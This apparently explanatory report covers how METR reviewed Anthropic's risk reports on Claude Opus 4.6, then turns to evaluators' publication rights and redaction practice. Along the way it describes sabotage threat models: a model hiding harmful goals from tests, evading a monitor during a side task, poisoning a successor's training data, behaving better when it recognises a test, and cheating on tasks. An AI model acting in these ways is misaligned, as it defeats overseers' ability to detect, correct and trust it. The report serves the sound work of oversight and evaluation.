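Readers who see only the published objections can't tell why a reviewer dropped others. Suppose a reviewer objects that the hypothetical model Larch had only ten minutes for each hacking task. The developer could repeat the test with a full day for each task, withdraw the claim that relied on the test, or show the reviewer confidential results from a longer test. Any of these might persuade the reviewer to drop the objection, but the public learns more about Larch only if the developer repeats the test and publishes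 the results.

The sabotage review of Opus 4.6 is much more informative, because METR listed what it removed. One of the two significant objections was that Anthropic had concentrated on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, when such goals could also arise in other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic should say more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in terms that a test could prove wrong. METR dropped both after Anthropic revised the report. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

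METR softened another objection after Anthropic gave it private information. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power, and METR at first considered the information about this scan significantly inadequate. Anthropic then shared more results and told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. METR reduced the objection to a minor one. In this case METR told its readers about the exchange, so they can see roughly what changed its mind.

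A developer's answer can also make a reviewer more suspicious. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without attracting a monitor's attention. Opus 4.6 did significantly better at this than earlier models, and METR expected that further training could raise its score again. Anthropic replied privately that its experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

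METR's two main disagreements remained after the revision. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognize Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them than it would elsewhere. It also thought Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unsupervised. In its own time-horizon measurements, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in identical ways. METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

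To settle the two disagreements, Anthropic would have needed to find out how often the model recognized a test and whether that changed its behavior, and to design harder tests of its abilities. It sent its revised report 20 days after the first version, which was enough time to rewrite an argument but probably not to do that research. So the number of objections fell by more than a third, but the most important ones remained.

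### Two versions of the same review

For the pilot, METR published only its opinion of the final report. In 2026 it began publishing two reviews, one of the report before Anthropic revised it and one that took account of the revisions. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the sabotage report "as originally received".

One practical reason is that Anthropic had not yet published the revised text. When METR released its reviews on 12 March, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the 3 March draft. A reader who compared the later review with the public report might have wondered why METR didn't mention an obvious flaw.

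The earlier review is also better evidence of how well Anthropic argues without help. Anthropic's policy rarely requires outside review, so it may publish its next report without it. A reader who has seen only the revised argument could easily trust the next report too much. The later review is more useful to someone who only wants to know which objections still apply.

For the section on automated research, METR wrote the second version of its review before Anthropic had made the changes, so that version assumes Anthropic will correct two errors. A reader who started with it might not realize that the public report still contained the errors. METR again advised readers to use the original, and promised another review if Anthropic's actual changes materially affected its opinion.

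Anthropic answered METR's questions and saw a draft before METR finished its first review of the sabotage report. In that review, METR marked three objections as resolved by private correspondence but left them in the text, so readers can still see them. The review of automated research is harder to trace. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished on 27 April. Its appendix compares the two finished versions with each other but not with the March list, so an objection could have disappeared in those 33 days without readers being able to tell.

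### A survey of sixteen employees

The third review contains METR's harshest verdict. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to fully automate research in important fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be of much further use, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

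The crucial question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Of the 16 employees surveyed, eleven chose "unlikely", three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible, according to the system card that METR quotes. Anthropic contacted the five who had not chosen "unlikely" and then reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

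METR had criticized this summary in its March review of the sabotage report. It thought "0 of 16" overstated the result, and it could not tell how much pressure the five employees had felt to change their answers. During the next review, Anthropic gave METR summaries of the follow-up conversations. One of the five, it turned out, had never directly answered the question. As METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains, Anthropic believed this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a negative. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing.

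METR classed the miscount as a significant issue but removed it from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It also removed a minor issue. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left that word out of the report, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

Correcting the count did little to improve the survey as evidence. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50 percent. Sixteen employees would have given the same unanimous result whether each put the chance at 45 percent or at one in a thousand. The survey therefore could not show that the risk was very low, which was Anthropic's aim.

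METR found several other weaknesses:

- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. Someone who had misread the question and chosen "unlikely" would never have received a message, so the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
- The survey's title mentioned the ASL-4 threshold, its opening line described it as one of the main inputs on "ruling out" that threshold, and the table with the crucial question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge employees toward the convenient answer.
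- METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It was especially doubtful about guesses at what a new model could do after improvements that nobody had made yet.
- Sixteen people is a small sample.

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for all other fields, assuming that a model would automate AI research before, say, dangerous biological research. METR thought this was probably right, but Anthropic had offered no explicit argument for it, and METR lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to examine it closely.

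The other gap is that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it. In a laboratory, people might still choose the direction of the research while AI systems write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze the results. A survey might find that AI could not replace the researchers, but progress could still become fast enough to cause the dangers that Anthropic was worried about. METR therefore rated itself "uncertain" about whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

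METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed. Private information from Anthropic helped, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made and details of how employees used it. But METR also needed evidence from its own evaluations and from the absence of any credible public report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a field.

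Some of METR's suggested changes would have taken very little effort. Anthropic could have offered the answer "very unlikely", defined as below 1 percent, or let employees write any percentage. It could have asked more people, used neutral wording and reported how long each person had worked with the model. METR also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly the company's algorithms were becoming more efficient. Anthropic could have made most of the changes to the survey before the release if an outsider had read the questionnaire first.

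### Evidence from after the release

When METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusions in 2026, it relied partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. In the sabotage review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. By the time of the review of automated research, the public had used the model for months, and this evidence mattered much more.

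METR therefore agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low on the evidence available by March or May, which doesn't settle whether Anthropic had good enough reason to believe this on 5 February. With only the earlier evidence, METR probably would still have agreed about sabotage, but with less confidence. It found the published argument about automated research inadequate. Anthropic may have had better reasons than it published, but METR saw some of its private evidence and still wanted more.

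The timing also affected how METR graded the flaws. Without the outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the reply had not reassured it. The same 16-answer survey might therefore have been rated critical in early February and significant in May. A reader who sees that METR found no critical issues could wrongly conclude that the argument was nearly good enough from the start.

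Months of public use are good evidence about whether Opus 4.6 can automate research, because many people would have had a reason to try to automate a scientific field with it and to announce it if they succeeded. Public use is less reassuring about sabotage, because a model that poisoned its successor's training data or hid a flaw in safety research might cause no visible incident for a long time. It also reveals little about what a model does inside Anthropic, where several of the dangers in the sabotage report would begin.

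In the pilot, Anthropic deliberately left out most of what it had learned about Opus 4 after the release, because it wanted an argument that it could apply to later models with similar abilities. Such an argument is harder to write, but a company could use it to decide whether to release a new model. An argument that depends on months of uneventful use can justify keeping a model available, or perhaps releasing a very similar one, but it can't justify the first release of a much more capable model, since the company would have to run the risk to collect the evidence.

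### Fewer errors, fewer visible objections

The wrong statement about training is the best argument for reviewing in private first. METR only had to ask for details, without proving that Anthropic was mistaken, and Anthropic's staff then did an investigation that no outsider could have done. If METR had published its suspicion instead, Anthropic might have investigated just as thoroughly, but it would also have had a public position to defend. The miscounted survey answer came to light in a similar way, from information that Anthropic volunteered.

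When errors are corrected privately, everyone who relies on the published report loses useful information. Even resolved objections help readers judge how careful a developer is, and they warn other developers who may have made the same mistake. The miscount changed one answer in 16, but it also showed that Anthropic had turned an unclear answer into a reassuring one in the evidence it relied on most. Readers would not have learned this if METR had published only the updated review, without the appendix that lists the changes.

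Extra time can also reduce the number of objections without improving the evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* says that the pilot team did not endorse every concern the reviewers had raised, and that more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements. The team decided to publish instead of waiting for agreement. That was probably better for readers, who got a review with three significant objections intact. After another month of discussion, Anthropic might have answered some of them, or METR might have settled for more careful wording.

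Publishing both versions with a list of changes avoids most of this loss, because the developer can correct errors and readers can still see them. It requires some extra writing from METR. Readers still can't see objections that METR withdrew before finishing the first version, and they have to take METR's word that private information justified a change of mind. The method also works only if the developer allows publication, and Anthropic had the right to veto both 2026 reviews.

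## Who may publish an adverse finding

An evaluator's freedom to publish depends first on what it had access to. Anyone with an account can usually test a model that is already on sale and publish the results without asking the developer. An evaluator who wants to test the model earlier, or to read the developer's internal evidence, normally has to sign a nondisclosure agreement, a contract to keep what it learns confidential. The developer then controls some of what the evaluator may publish, though how much varies widely.

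### From free publication to the developer's final say

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a hypothetical model, Larch, solves 19 of 40 hacking tasks, after its developer reported a score of 2. The table starts with the arrangement that leaves the evaluator most independent.

| Arrangement | What the public might read about Larch |
|---|---|
| The evaluator publishes freely once the model is on sale | Larch solved 19 of the 40 tasks, and the developer's score was wrong because its software cut attempts short |
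| The evaluator publishes after the developer has checked the text for confidential material | The same result, somewhat later, and perhaps without the details of the software |
| The developer writes a summary, and the evaluator checks it | Outside testers found some hacking ability, but Larch did not complete a full break-in |
| The developer publishes excerpts and has the final say over them | "Larch failed most of the tasks we set" |

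Every entry is true, including the last, since Larch failed 21 of the 40 tasks. An evaluator who may only correct factual errors could not object to the developer's summary, even though it omits the most important number. The excerpt is arguably worse, because readers will take it as the evaluator's own verdict, but know the developer wrote the summary. An honest developer could use either method fairly, but readers could not check whether it had.

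In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the terms that eight developers offered. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers later models, with evidence up to 3 June. Most of the answers come from the companies.

| Developer | Terms in the 2025 comparison | Terms in the 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: free publication of tests on the released model; for earlier tests, publication after approval, company summaries or excerpts | GPT-5.5: the same, and some findings stay private |
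| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: publication after company review; company summaries | Claude Opus 4.7: the same |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: company staff wrote the reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro: company summaries, with the final say over their content |
| xAI | Grok 4: publication after company review | Grok 4.1: not specified |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: free publication after release | GLM-5: no outside testing before release |
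| Meta | Llama 4: no information | Muse Spark: the company summarized some findings; terms not specified |

The institute found no public information about outside testing at DeepSeek or Alibaba in either year, or at Mistral, which it added in 2026. Google DeepMind became more open in one way: it named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, after naming none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers who doubt the company's summary now know which testers to ask, though contracts may prevent those testers from answering.

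Freedom to publish is also of little use without a suitable evaluator. In 2025 Z.ai offered the broadest publication rights in the comparison, but the evaluator it named, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to a government ministry, and the work covered what Z.ai called "general safety issues". An evaluator with narrower rights could easily tell the public more if it tested for more serious dangers.

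The institute's questionnaire also offered developers a stricter option: committing in advance to reprint an independently written report, without redactions, in the model card (another name for a system card). None of the three companies that described their terms chose it. Reprinting would do more than free publication to get an adverse finding read, because journalists and customers read system cards, whereas few people may read a report on an evaluator's own website. Fortune, for example, found Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card.

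### What the contracts cover

Contracts between developers and outside testers are rarely public, though OpenAI published excerpts from its own in November 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for more rigorous outside review, describes these arrangements as bespoke and says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information.

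Under one of these excerpts, an evaluator may publish its work only if the use is noncommercial, the text reveals no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes everything an unreleased model produces, and therefore the evaluator's own results from testing it. Once OpenAI releases the model, those results are no longer confidential for this reason, but the evaluator still needs written approval.

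The definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots". If an evaluator found a serious fault in a snapshot that OpenAI never released, the finding would apparently stay confidential even after OpenAI released a later version. Apollo's warning about Anthropic's Opus 4 was a finding of this kind, and it became public only because Anthropic published it. A developer with terms like OpenAI's could have fixed the fault, or believed it had, and kept the warning private.

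The terms of the agreement are confidential, so an evaluator bound by them would need permission even to tell readers that the developer could have stopped the report. OpenAI has reduced this problem for its own testers by publishing the excerpts.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is more lenient. It lets researchers publish noncommercial results from the public version of a model without approval, and it ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. But a finding withheld for two years would concern a model that few people still used. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and was offering rewards for attacks on GPT-5.5 by the following April.

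Some rewards for red-team findings come with a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single method of getting GPT-5.5 to answer five dangerous biology questions. Participants had to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential, even though the model was public. Someone who found the same method without joining the program would not have signed that agreement. Anthropic runs a similar private program but lets participants reveal that it exists and that they took part. Google lets researchers decide when to disclose their findings, but it expects advance notice and may refuse a reward if a disclosure puts users in immediate danger.

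### Approval and veto

Strictly speaking, publication review only lets the developer read a text before the public does, so that it can point out mistakes or prepare a reply. A right to redact also lets it remove passages, and a publication veto lets it block the whole text. A contract that requires written approval gives the developer all of these powers, because it can withhold approval.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it published does not limit the reasons it can refuse approval. It has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. METR said that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5 report did not lead METR to change the report's conclusions or tone.

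METR's 2026 agreement with Anthropic explicitly let Anthropic veto publication of METR's sabotage review, because the two organizations were still piloting the process. Anthropic's control was mainly meant for removing sensitive information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had removed any. METR sent Anthropic both versions of the review on 4 March and published them eight days later. Anthropic had the same power over METR's later review of Anthropic's section on automated research. It vetoed neither review, although the later one was harsh. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

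Two published reviews are weak evidence about how developers use this power, since the public never sees a review that was vetoed. A separate term of the agreement on the sabotage review is more useful, because under it Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. If METR's review had never appeared, outsiders would have known it was missing.

### What silence tells a reader

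How much they could have inferred depends on why reviews go missing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. An evaluator reviews every model, publicly announces each review, and always finds the flaw if there is one. One review in ten goes unpublished for an innocent reason, such as the evaluator running out of time. Developers veto half of the remaining adverse reviews and none of the favorable ones.

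| | Flawed models | Sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Review unpublished for an innocent reason | 20 | 80 |
| Review vetoed | 90 | 0 |
| Review published | 90 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

A reader who hears that a review has begun, and then hears nothing more, is looking at one of 190 models. Of these, 110 are flawed, so the chance of a flaw has risen from 20 percent to about 58 percent. In the notation of probability:

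P(flaw | silence) = (0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.58

The review of a flawed model has a 0.55 chance of staying unpublished. The chance that it goes unpublished for innocent reasons is 0.1, and vetoes block half of the remaining 0.9, which adds 0.45.

The published reviews, by contrast, understate how many models are flawed. Only 90 of the 810 are adverse, so someone who counted them would put the share of flawed models at 11 percent, when the true figure is 20 percent.

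If evaluators review only one model in ten and announce nothing, most models have no published review because nobody reviewed them. Among the 1,000 models, 919 have no published review, and 191 of those are flawed, so the chance that a model without one is flawed is about 21 percent, almost exactly what it was before. Developers still veto half of the adverse reviews that could have appeared, but readers have almost no reason to suspect any particular developer.

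Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the general principle in separate 1981 papers about a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. If every developer holds a review with a score from 1 to 10, everyone knows this, and nobody can fake a score, a developer with a 10 will publish it. Readers then know that a silent developer has at most a 9, so the developer with a 9 publishes too, because otherwise readers would lump it in with worse ones. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7 and so on, until readers take silence to mean the lowest score. In theory, then, a developer would gain nothing by vetoing publication.

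This argument fails if readers can't be sure that the seller has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company with bad news can then stay silent and pass for a company with no news. An AI developer can do the same if its reviews are unannounced. Announcing them makes this much harder, but still possible, because some announced reviews go unpublished for innocent reasons.

The chance that there is a flaw when a review goes missing depends heavily on how many reviews go missing innocently. If only 1 percent of announced reviews went missing innocently and developers vetoed half of the remaining adverse ones, a missing review would mean a 93 percent chance of a flaw. At the same veto rate, that chance would fall to 27 percent if half of all reviews went missing innocently.

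Letting evaluators announce their reviews makes a veto more damaging to the developer, but a developer with an adverse review may still prefer to veto it. If developers vetoed every adverse review, a reader who knew about a review but saw no report would put the chance of a flaw at about 71 percent. That is bad for the developer, but better than a published report that proves the flaw.

Evaluators sometimes have innocent reasons for publishing nothing. METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, although it had early access. According to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute, METR had limited capacity and was prioritizing a broader pilot with the company. OpenAI also said that some evaluators, including the American and British government institutes, sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. Both explanations are plausible, but the public learned of them from the developer.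 An evaluator could remove much of the doubt by publishing a single sentence, such as "we ran out of time" or "the developer did not approve our report", if its contract allowed it.

Readers also need to know when a review is overdue. METR took about two months to review the section on automated research, and during that time a veto would have looked the same to readers as a slow review. If an evaluator announces a due date along with the review, readers can start asking questions once that date has passed.

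### Why developers want control

OpenAI says it reviews what evaluators publish for confidentiality, intellectual property and factual accuracy. Publication can also create a security risk, since an evaluator who describes exactly how a model helped to plan a biological attack gives readers part of the plan. A review of how a company trains its models can also reveal trade secrets that help competitors train theirs. Anthropic's check of the sabotage review led METR to reword a minor objection that revealed too much about changes in training between two models.

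Evaluators can also be wrong. The people who ran the Larch tests might have counted some tasks twice, and the developer is most likely to notice. Showing the developer the draft before publication can prevent a public argument over a counting error.

These are good reasons to let the developer read a draft and remove dangerous or secret details, but much weaker reasons for a veto. The evaluator can usually leave out the method of an attack and still report that it worked, and a developer who thinks a finding is mistaken can publish a reply beside it. A veto is easier to defend in the rare cases where even a summary would be dangerous, but a contract could limit the veto to those cases.

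The better argument for a general veto is that some developers might not let evaluators in without one. The 2025 position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* reports that security worries already make many companies hesitant to grant deep access. A company that has never tried outside review may reasonably fear what an evaluator will reveal. A review whose publication the developer can block is better than no review, because the developer's staff will at least read it. This argument is most convincing for a developer's first review, and becomes less so each time the developer goes through a review without being harmed by publication.

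The same paper argues that evaluators also need privacy, because without it people can't fully trust their independence or their results. A developer that records an evaluator's prompts can see an adverse finding before the evaluator has written it up. It could then prepare its defense, or train the model on those questions so that the model passes the next round without becoming safer. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it does not record outside testers' prompts or the model's answers, although testers share them where both sides agree. OpenAI deletes such records on request when technically possible, but sometimes it can't for unreleased products.

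### Depending on the next invitation

A developer can discourage an unwelcome report even without a veto, because it decides whom to invite next time. An evaluator that specializes in unreleased models can do little of its work without access. It could soften a finding to protect the relationship without either side mentioning it, and outsiders could not easily tell.

Money can add to the pressure. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors and promises that payment never depends on their results. But a company can pay for an adverse report in full and then hire someone else for the next model. When the Future of Life Institute asked about independence, OpenAI named only METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. Its list of organizations with no governance ties also included Apollo Research,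 SecureBio and Irregular. These three would apparently have more to lose if OpenAI stopped working with them, though that doesn't show that they have ever softened a report. OpenAI also gives all assessors free use of its models as needed, which it does not count as a financial incentive.

METR declines payment from OpenAI but needs access as much as the other evaluators do. So readers need to know more about an evaluator than its finances.

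### Proposals for fixed terms

Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, want to replace individually negotiated reviews with something closer to a financial audit. An auditor would choose its own methods and use deep access to private information to check the developer's claims. The developer would have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions. It could still catch mistakes, which is the most useful part of publication review, but could not suppress a correct finding.

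Under the proposed plan, the public might get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. An adverse finding could then reach people with power over the company even if the public version was vague.

Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine, and people who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on audits. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises financial auditors in the United States. The risk of losing accreditation would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients.

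Each report would also rate the assurance it offers on a scale of one to four. At level one the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at level four the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and think levels three and four are not yet feasible. A reader who saw "level one" on a favorable report would know that the company could still have misled the auditor.

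Evaluators have also begun to set terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce hosted the launch, and its event announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised the release of a new standard there. A shared standard could strengthen the evaluators' bargaining position. A developer can replace a single evaluator that refuses to accept a veto, but if all the leading evaluators refuse, it has to give up the veto, settle for a less respected reviewer or explain why it has no outside review.

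Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies contribute to a common fund, so that an evaluator's income would not depend on the company it was criticizing. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Because the Forum represents the developers, the fund would need rules to stop its contributors from choosing the evaluators. Evaluators would still have to ask the developer for access to an unreleased model.

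## How redactions are made and checked

An evaluator with permission to publish must still protect the developer's secrets, so the developer may remove passages from the evaluator's review as well as from its own published safety argument. These redactions can hide an adverse finding in the review or the evidence behind a claim in the developer's report. The developer has a conflict of interest when it redacts the review, because adverse findings embarrass it.

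The developer first marks the passages it wants to remove from its own report and gives its reasons. It then writes replacement text, which can be a simple notice of the removal or a vaguer statement of the same fact. A reviewer who has read the original compares it with the public version and comments publicly on the changes without revealing the redacted information. In the 2025 pilot on Claude Opus 4, METR received the replacement text with the first draft and could read the edited report alongside the original.

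### What Anthropic may remove

Section 3.5 of Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for redaction:

- Legal compliance, which includes export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties.
- Intellectual property protection, which includes technical details of models and training, trade secrets and "other confidential business information".
- Public safety, if someone could exploit the information to cause harm.
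- The personal privacy of individuals.

These are broad, and Anthropic does not limit itself to them. It could promise a supplier confidentiality and then cite the contract as a legal reason. Embarrassment isn't on the list, but many embarrassing facts about how a company trains its models are also confidential business information. (Statutes set their own grounds for redacting the documents they require.)

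Anthropic's only firm duty to the public under this section is to disclose that each redaction exists. It aims to minimize redactions and explain each one briefly, though it warns that many explanations will be very high-level. It doesn't have to reveal how much text is missing or which conclusion depends on that text. In the contents list of its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "[Appendix redacted]", so the list doesn't reveal the appendix's subject.

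Employees can also check the redactions, but fewer can do so than before. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and other staff with regular clearance get a "minimally-redacted" version. Anthropic explained that some information is material to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The passages that most employees can no longer read may therefore be among the most important.

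Outside reviewers get everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, and Anthropic expects such withholding to be uncommon. It may divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. A reviewer who reads only the section on biological weapons might then miss a redacted passage elsewhere that undermines that section.

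### METR's four tests

METR judges redactions by their scope, their justification, the balance of interests and their materiality. Anthropic asked METR to use these criteria in the pilot, and Anthropic's policy now requires them in formal external reviews.

The clearest results concern Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote in its introduction that it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. METR read the five missing passages and reached these conclusions:

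| Test | Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the developer remove, and how much? | Five passages, each with a footnote; most of the content is intellectual property |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons right? | Broadly yes, with reservations about two labels |
| Balance | Do the redactions weigh the developer's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
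| Materiality | Do the redactions matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Anthropic labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection". METR accepted the labels overall but noted that one of these passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic's current policy puts intellectual property and commercially sensitive information under the same heading, so the label fits the company's own categories. But a reader who took it literally might think the passage described a secret training method when it concerned, say, a contract or a budget.

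The fifth label was "public safety reasons", which METR wanted to widen to "public safety and operational security reasons". Operational security means hiding from adversaries how an organization protects itself. With the original label, a reader might assume that Anthropic had removed something useful to terrorists. The wider label suggests that the passage also concerned the company's own defenses, which would be useful to know because the argument that Opus 4.6 could not get away with sabotage depends partly on them.

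METR did not identify the passage that Anthropic could have partly published, so readers can't ask for it.

Anthropic's wording of the materiality test has a more serious weakness, which is that it covers only redactions that matter to the reviewer's disagreements. A redaction would pass even if it hid the main reason a reviewer agreed with the developer, and the public could not see the best evidence for the claim. METR used a broader test in the pilot, reporting which redactions were material to its assessment of the claims, including claims it accepted. To decide when outside review is compulsory, Anthropic's policy uses a better test, which is whether someone with only the public version could meaningfully assess whether they agree.

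### Replacing a secret with a summary

Developers can sometimes publish the useful part of a secret and withhold the rest. Suppose the developer of a model called Larch argues that Larch can't be much better at hacking than Alder, an older model that people have used safely for a year. The developer's evidence is that Larch had only seven times as much effective compute as Alder, where effective compute is computation adjusted for better algorithms. The exact figure would help competitors, so the developer considers three replacements for it.

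| Public text | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|
| "Larch had [redacted] times the effective compute of Alder." | Nothing about the size of the increase |
| "Larch had less than ten times the effective compute of Alder." | Whether an increase of up to tenfold could bring a large jump in ability |
| "We gave an outside reviewer our estimate of the increase." | Who has seen the figure, and whether that reviewer accepts the claim |

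The best replacement for "seven" is "at most ten", because it hides the exact figure and barely weakens the argument. If seven is small enough to make the developer's point, ten probably is too.

A similar problem arose in the pilot, when Anthropic redacted its evidence against a dramatic difference in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and the later Opus 4.1. METR considered this evidence especially important for judging what Opus 4 could do and whether the report's conclusion also covered Opus 4.1, and recommended that Anthropic summarize it.

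In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate of the growth in effective compute and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, but the estimate and details stayed secret. METR thought this was appropriate, although it considered these the only redactions material to its assessment. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence supported the claim, but not whether effective compute had grown twofold or twentyfold. An upper limit would have told them much more, though Anthropic might have worried that competitors could learn something even from a rough figure.

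### Redactions in the evaluator's own text

Anthropic's check of the text led to one change across METR's three reviews. METR reworded a minor objection in its sabotage review of Opus 4.6 to reveal less about how that model's scale and training differed from those of Opus 4.5.

METR did not identify the objection, but one on its list closely fits the description. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that the older model's good record made dangerous goals in the newer one very unlikely. METR replied that the changes were "plausibly significant enough" to rule out strong assurance based on the older model's behavior. Readers can see that METR disagrees, but they can't judge who is right without knowing how large the changes were.

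According to METR, none of its major conclusions depended on the removed information. But readers can easily miss a rewording because, unlike a blacked-out line, it looks like ordinary text. They know about this rewording only because METR disclosed it in an appendix.

METR disclosed redactions much less precisely in its 2026 pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public information that could appear in the public report. Companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves but had no right to approve the report as a whole. Near the top of the public report, METR stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

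METR alone decided which redactions were important enough to note. It acknowledged that redactions had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, without any notice where they would have appeared. Each detail may have mattered little alone, but together they could have made a claim considerably more convincing. METR also had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company did.

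### Evidence that was never in the report

A reviewer can check a redaction only if the developer first put the passage in the report. In the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found no redactions to comment on. But the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence: internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs that AI progress was accelerating, and the survey of 16 employees. METR saw some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

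The section contained a miscounted survey answer, which METR discovered only through correspondence. If METR had checked only the redactions, it would have found nothing wrong with the section. A developer can also avoid arguments about redactions by writing a shorter report with less evidence, which may look more open than a detailed report with twenty passages blacked out.

In a smaller example, Anthropic wrote in the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that its automated scan of training tasks had failed on "a small minority" of them. METR learned privately that the figure was 4 percent. Because Anthropic had used a vaguer phrase instead of redacting the number, there was no footnote to show readers that a more exact figure existed. METR said it had not reviewed whether each piece of private information like this belonged in the report.

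A developer can also omit a danger because it doesn't know about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its February risk report during this period without considering the platforms as a source of risk. It later found no clearly concerning misuse but raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". A reviewer with the unredacted February report would not have found the problem behind any of the redactions.

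A reviewer needs access to more than the report to look for omissions. In the pilot's assurance checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything it knew that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. A false answer would be hard to excuse, but even an honest one covers only what the company knows. A voluntary reviewer can only ask for documents, whereas a party in court can demand ones that its opponent did not present, with a protective order to keep them confidential.

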